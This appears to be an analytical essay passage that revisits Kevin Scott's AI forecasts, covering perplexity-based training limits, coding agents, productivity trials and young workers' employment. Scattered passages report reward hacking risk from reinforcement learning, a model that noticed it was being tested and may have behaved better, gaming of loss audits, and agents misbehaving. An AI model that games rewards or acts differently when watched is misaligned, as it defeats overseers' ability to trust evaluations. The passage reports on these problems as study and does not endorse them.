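In the July 2024 interview, Scott said "we're not at diminishing marginal returns on scale up". He described progress as an exponential that outsiders can sample only every couple of years, because building a supercomputer and training a model on it takes that long. He would not say how good the next model would be, but said it would almost certainly be cheaper and less fragile. He also thought the quality of training data mattered more than quantity, and he returned to his old question about memory, calling a language model "the world's crappiest database".

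Models did get much better, and their progress sped up. The research group Epoch AI tracks the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. It found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that this score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began around the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more compute per question.

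Both methods use a lot of compute, so they fit a broad version of Scott's thesis. But in the essay he made a narrower forecast, that better models would need to be bigger and take more compute to train. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations each, and often far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the technology outlet 机器之心, reports that some of these models advanced the frontier.

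Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020, so the increase over six years was at most about 320-fold. At the pace of 2012 to 2018, it would have been 300,000-fold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits most of the gain in capability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. But he says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So Microsoft can do very well renting out compute even if Scott was wrong about what it would be used for.

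### The dispute over perplexity

Scott complained in 2022 that cognitive work has no unit. OpenAI has since proposed a measure for the models that do it. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to encode each token (a word or part of a word). If a text takes an average of 3 bits per token, the model's perplexity is 2^3 = 8. Its predictions are then as uncertain, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. At 2 bits, the perplexity would be 4. Researchers often quote the average number of bits, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss.

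In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that modern AI mostly uses what a model gains from learning to compress a very large body of data, much as Scott had suggested. On 22 November he published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

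These figures answer part of the question about diminishing returns. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them for METR, which evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) took the data as support for the view in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that before the speed-up, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

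Scott's 2024 claim was therefore right about the models but premature about pretraining, at least at OpenAI. The recent fall doesn't fully vindicate him, because OpenAI plotted its figures against dates rather than compute, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better algorithms. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve may be a result of how the improvement was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

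Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

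Four days later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the collaboration, but argued against making loss the basis for a limit. His main objection is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He showed this with OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
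|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet their capabilities differ greatly. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which is more capable. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, so the two disagree mainly about how much this matters.

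In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how fast open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, improve without better pretraining. Among models with the same perplexity, a measure of how well pretraining taught them to predict text, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on how far perplexity can improve could at most halve the speed of progress.

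Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a laboratory could worsen its figure at almost no commercial cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that assigns no probability to the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. They still favour a perplexity limit, provided that competent auditors check for such tricks, and would add other limits to it.

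Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need 12 bits to encode a sentence, but one splits it into four tokens and the other into six. The first averages 3 bits per token and has a perplexity of 8, while the second averages 2 bits and has a perplexity of 4, although they compress the sentence equally well. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This seems fixable, since an auditor could measure bits per character on a shared text.

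Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. He considers this more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, four recent Claude models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, in order from the weakest pretrained model to the strongest. He calls this evidence preliminary. The strongest model was the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would.

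Neither side can yet predict from a loss figure which kinds of useful work a model will be able to do. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but writes that he does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. If the pace since February continues, the company will reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that.

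## Does AI assist people's work or take it over?

Near the end of his essay, Scott says he would like AI to help him write code, sharpen his prose, manage "the deluge of information I crave" and make things in his workshop. He expected Codex and Copilot to help programmers, and thought they might also open programming to "many, many more people", since users could describe in ordinary language what they wanted the code to do. In each example, a person has the idea and the software helps carry it out.

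### How the first Copilot worked

OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning smaller versions of GPT-3, with up to 12 billion parameters, on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested it on 164 short programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. They counted a program as correct only if it passed automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% with a single attempt at each problem, while GPT-3 solved none.

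Scott presents Codex as an example of transfer learning, but it is a weaker example than it looks. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from GPT-3 made training faster but gave no better results than starting from an untrained network. They suspected that their code dataset was so large that the earlier training on ordinary text no longer mattered. Larger models did do better, and a Codex with 300 million parameters solved only 13.2% of the problems.

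When Codex made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one passed the tests for 70.2% of the problems. Copilot couldn't use this approach, because a programmer in the middle of typing has no tests ready and does not want to read 100 suggestions. It suggested the next few lines or a whole function, based on the surrounding code, and the programmer accepted, changed or ignored the suggestion. The programmer did all the checking, so "assistant" was a fair name for Copilot.

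### Trials with programmers

In May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release, a team mostly from Microsoft and GitHub ran the first controlled trial of the tool, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). The team gave Copilot to a random 45 of 95 freelance programmers. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, with higher pay for faster work. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The margin of error ran from 21% to 89%, so the estimate is very imprecise. The task was also small and self-contained, and the team did not examine the quality of the code.

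*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, notes that every later study of a broader population has found a smaller gain than the 2022 trial. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports that developers inside a company worked about 21% faster with AI. The largest of these studies, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, pools trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from roughly 6% to 46%. Comparing that 26% with the 2022 figure of 55.8% understates the drop, because the 2022 figure measures time saved per task, and someone who needs 55.8% less time per task could finish 126% more tasks.

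Experienced programmers may gain less from AI, or even lose time. METR (2026) describes a trial it ran in early 2025 with sixteen developers on major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (margin of error: 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to save them time.

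METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI seemed to shorten tasks by 18% for the original group and 4% for the newcomers, though both margins of error included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

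This reluctance is good evidence that programmers like the tools, but weaker evidence that the tools save as much time as programmers believe, because the first trial showed how wrong such beliefs can be. METR still thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, and that seems right.

Scott's hope for newcomers is harder to assess. Less experienced developers gained more in both the 2022 trial and the three-company trials. But all the participants could already program, and the freelancers in the 2022 trial averaged six years of experience. A tool that helps a junior programmer finish sooner might not help someone who can't tell whether the code is right.

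### Office work

Microsoft also sells an assistant called Copilot for email, documents and meetings, which is closer to Scott's other wishes. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Copilot on 7,137 workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. Each company gave Copilot to a random selection of its volunteers, and the researchers tracked everyone's use of Microsoft's software for six months. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft.

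Workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a saving of 31%. The average saving among everyone who received it, including people who hardly used it, was 1.3 hours. Regular users also appeared to finish documents 5% to 25% faster. But they did not write significantly more documents, and they spent as long in meetings as before, even though people used Copilot most in meetings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that a worker can change some habits alone, but that shortening meetings requires everyone to agree. The median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot.

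The time saved on email is a modest success for Scott's wish to manage information. The researchers in the trial saw how long people spent in each program but not what they produced, so they couldn't tell whether Copilot improved anyone's writing. A worker who answered email faster but worse would have looked like a success. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people used the extra hours for anything useful.

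### From assistants to agents

Programmers have since moved on to tools that need much less attention. Autocomplete tools, like the first Copilot, suggest code as someone types. An interactive agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, writes and edits whole files while the developer works alongside it. An autonomous agent works on a task independently and returns a finished change for someone to review. OpenAI has reused the name Codex for one such agent.

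Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared the effects of all three kinds of tool on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the year before. The study was not randomized, so developers may have adopted a tool just when they planned to write more code, although the team found no sign that adopters' output had already been growing faster than that of their matches. Developers who used all three kinds of tool produced about 17 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They worked on 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use.

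Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review code and decide when to release it, and more code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means a fixed recipe, such as one steering wheel per car, and higher numbers mean that one ingredient can more easily replace another. Suppose that code and human effort matter equally and both start at 1. The standard formula then gives

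output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Writing code faster therefore soon stops adding much output, unless AI also takes over some of the reviewing.

The same team looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had risen sharply since mid-2025 on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but had risen less or hardly at all on the other two. The increase is consistent with Scott's hope that many more people would start programming, but the figures don't show who made the apps. Total use of new apps did not rise, and a growing share of them failed to find even a modest audience. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

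In a striking example of what agents can do, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month, and mistakes in handling memory had kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner had an unreleased model and was working for Claude's maker, Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

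Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for errors, and another fixed them. Early on, the copies kept undoing each other's work, so he had Claude change the instructions. None of the code worked at first. The copies then ran Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, and corrected the code until every test passed, a step that Copilot had to leave out in 2022.

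The job cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The translation introduced 19 known faults, which he says the team has fixed. The programmer Willison (2026) found evidence in his own copy of Claude Code that Anthropic was already using the new version. But translation suits agents unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the tests could check it, so nobody had to decide what was worth building.

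This could count as either assistance or replacement. Sumner writes that his team would never have done the rewrite by hand and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. If so, Claude let people do something new, which Brynjolfsson would count as augmentation. For a company that had already assigned three engineers to the rewrite, the same work by Claude would have been automation.

### Measuring work by human time

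OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a wider range of work, all of it inside the company. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the task, with agents completing 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only about a quarter of the work of writing code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still called humans "central to AI development" and that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

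OpenAI's method partly answers Scott's complaint that cognitive work has no unit, by using human time as a common scale for tasks as different as debugging and data analysis. Human time is a rougher unit than the joule, though, because a task that takes one researcher two hours might take another a day. It also doesn't measure whether the result was worth having. And because people choose which tasks to give the AI, a rising success rate could partly mean that they have learned which ones to keep for themselves.

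OpenAI has also published cases of its agents misbehaving, which fits Russell's view that engineers have to design helpfulness into a machine.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson warned about automation in 2022 and has since looked for early signs of it in payroll records covering millions of Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, after adjusting for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it, as one would expect from his 2022 argument.

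The team updated the study in August 2026. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that by the updated study's measure, the employment gap between young people in highly exposed jobs and those in less exposed ones grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. The figure doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs, because a gap also opens if exposed jobs hold steady while other jobs grow.

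AI may not have caused all of the gap either. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widespread. It is also larger in the payroll data than in some national surveys. The results depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers adjust for each firm's overall hiring. This matters for the 16% figure, which relied on an adjustment of this kind. The researchers found no clear link between exposure to AI and falling employment across workers of all ages. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), relaying a Washington Post interview, quotes Brynjolfsson as seeing "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction".

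Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found less effect even among the young. They examined recent graduates in the US government's monthly household survey from June to August 2026. Unemployment had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

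Both findings could be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead is missing from the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's result counts against the more alarming forecasts for 2026, though there may have been an increase too small to show up clearly in three months of survey data.

If the Stanford pattern is real, it complicates Scott's hope of opening up programming. Less experienced programmers gain most from the tools, but companies may be offering fewer of the jobs where they would use them. 冷眸 argues that AI has taken over the searches, first drafts and spreadsheets on which new employees used to practise. This is close to what Guest calls displacement, since the person who loses the chance to learn might never have used the tool.

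### Scott's view in 2026

Scott returned to these questions in a talk in San Francisco on 1 June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality*, he argued that models could already do more than people were using them for, and that better models would not automatically be adopted quickly. He was enthusiastic about agents and said that much of what he was building with them had not been possible the previous November. So one of his four wishes had come true, at least for prototypes he could start from scratch.

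He also explained why programming had moved faster than other fields. An agent can run its code and get the result immediately, as Sumner's did. A model can propose a particle physics experiment, but people then have to set it up and run it on very expensive equipment. He warned that producing a lot with AI does not make the output valuable, and that the obstacles he listed "don't go away just as a function of scaling up an AI model".

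That is a substantial addition to the 2022 essay, in which Scott says little about how better tools lead to useful results. The evidence supports him. Seventeen times as much code came with only 30% more releases, which clearly shows activity growing faster than value, and the office workers who saved hours on email still had as many meetings as before.

His claim about oversight is weaker. "You're always going to have human oversight," he said, calling autonomy "a little bit of a pipe dream". People still oversaw the agents in 2026. Sumner planned the translation, watched it and decided when it was finished. But in 2022 a programmer looked at each suggestion before accepting it, whereas Sumner relied on tests and other copies of Claude to check most of a million new lines of code. He supervised the process, and if he had missed a fault in it, the tests would have been the main safeguard.

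Scott gave good reasons why people should keep overseeing agents, chiefly that others need to be able to trust the results, but that doesn't mean people always will. If Demirer and colleagues are right, human review is one of the main limits on the gains from AI, so companies that want larger gains have a reason to do less of it.
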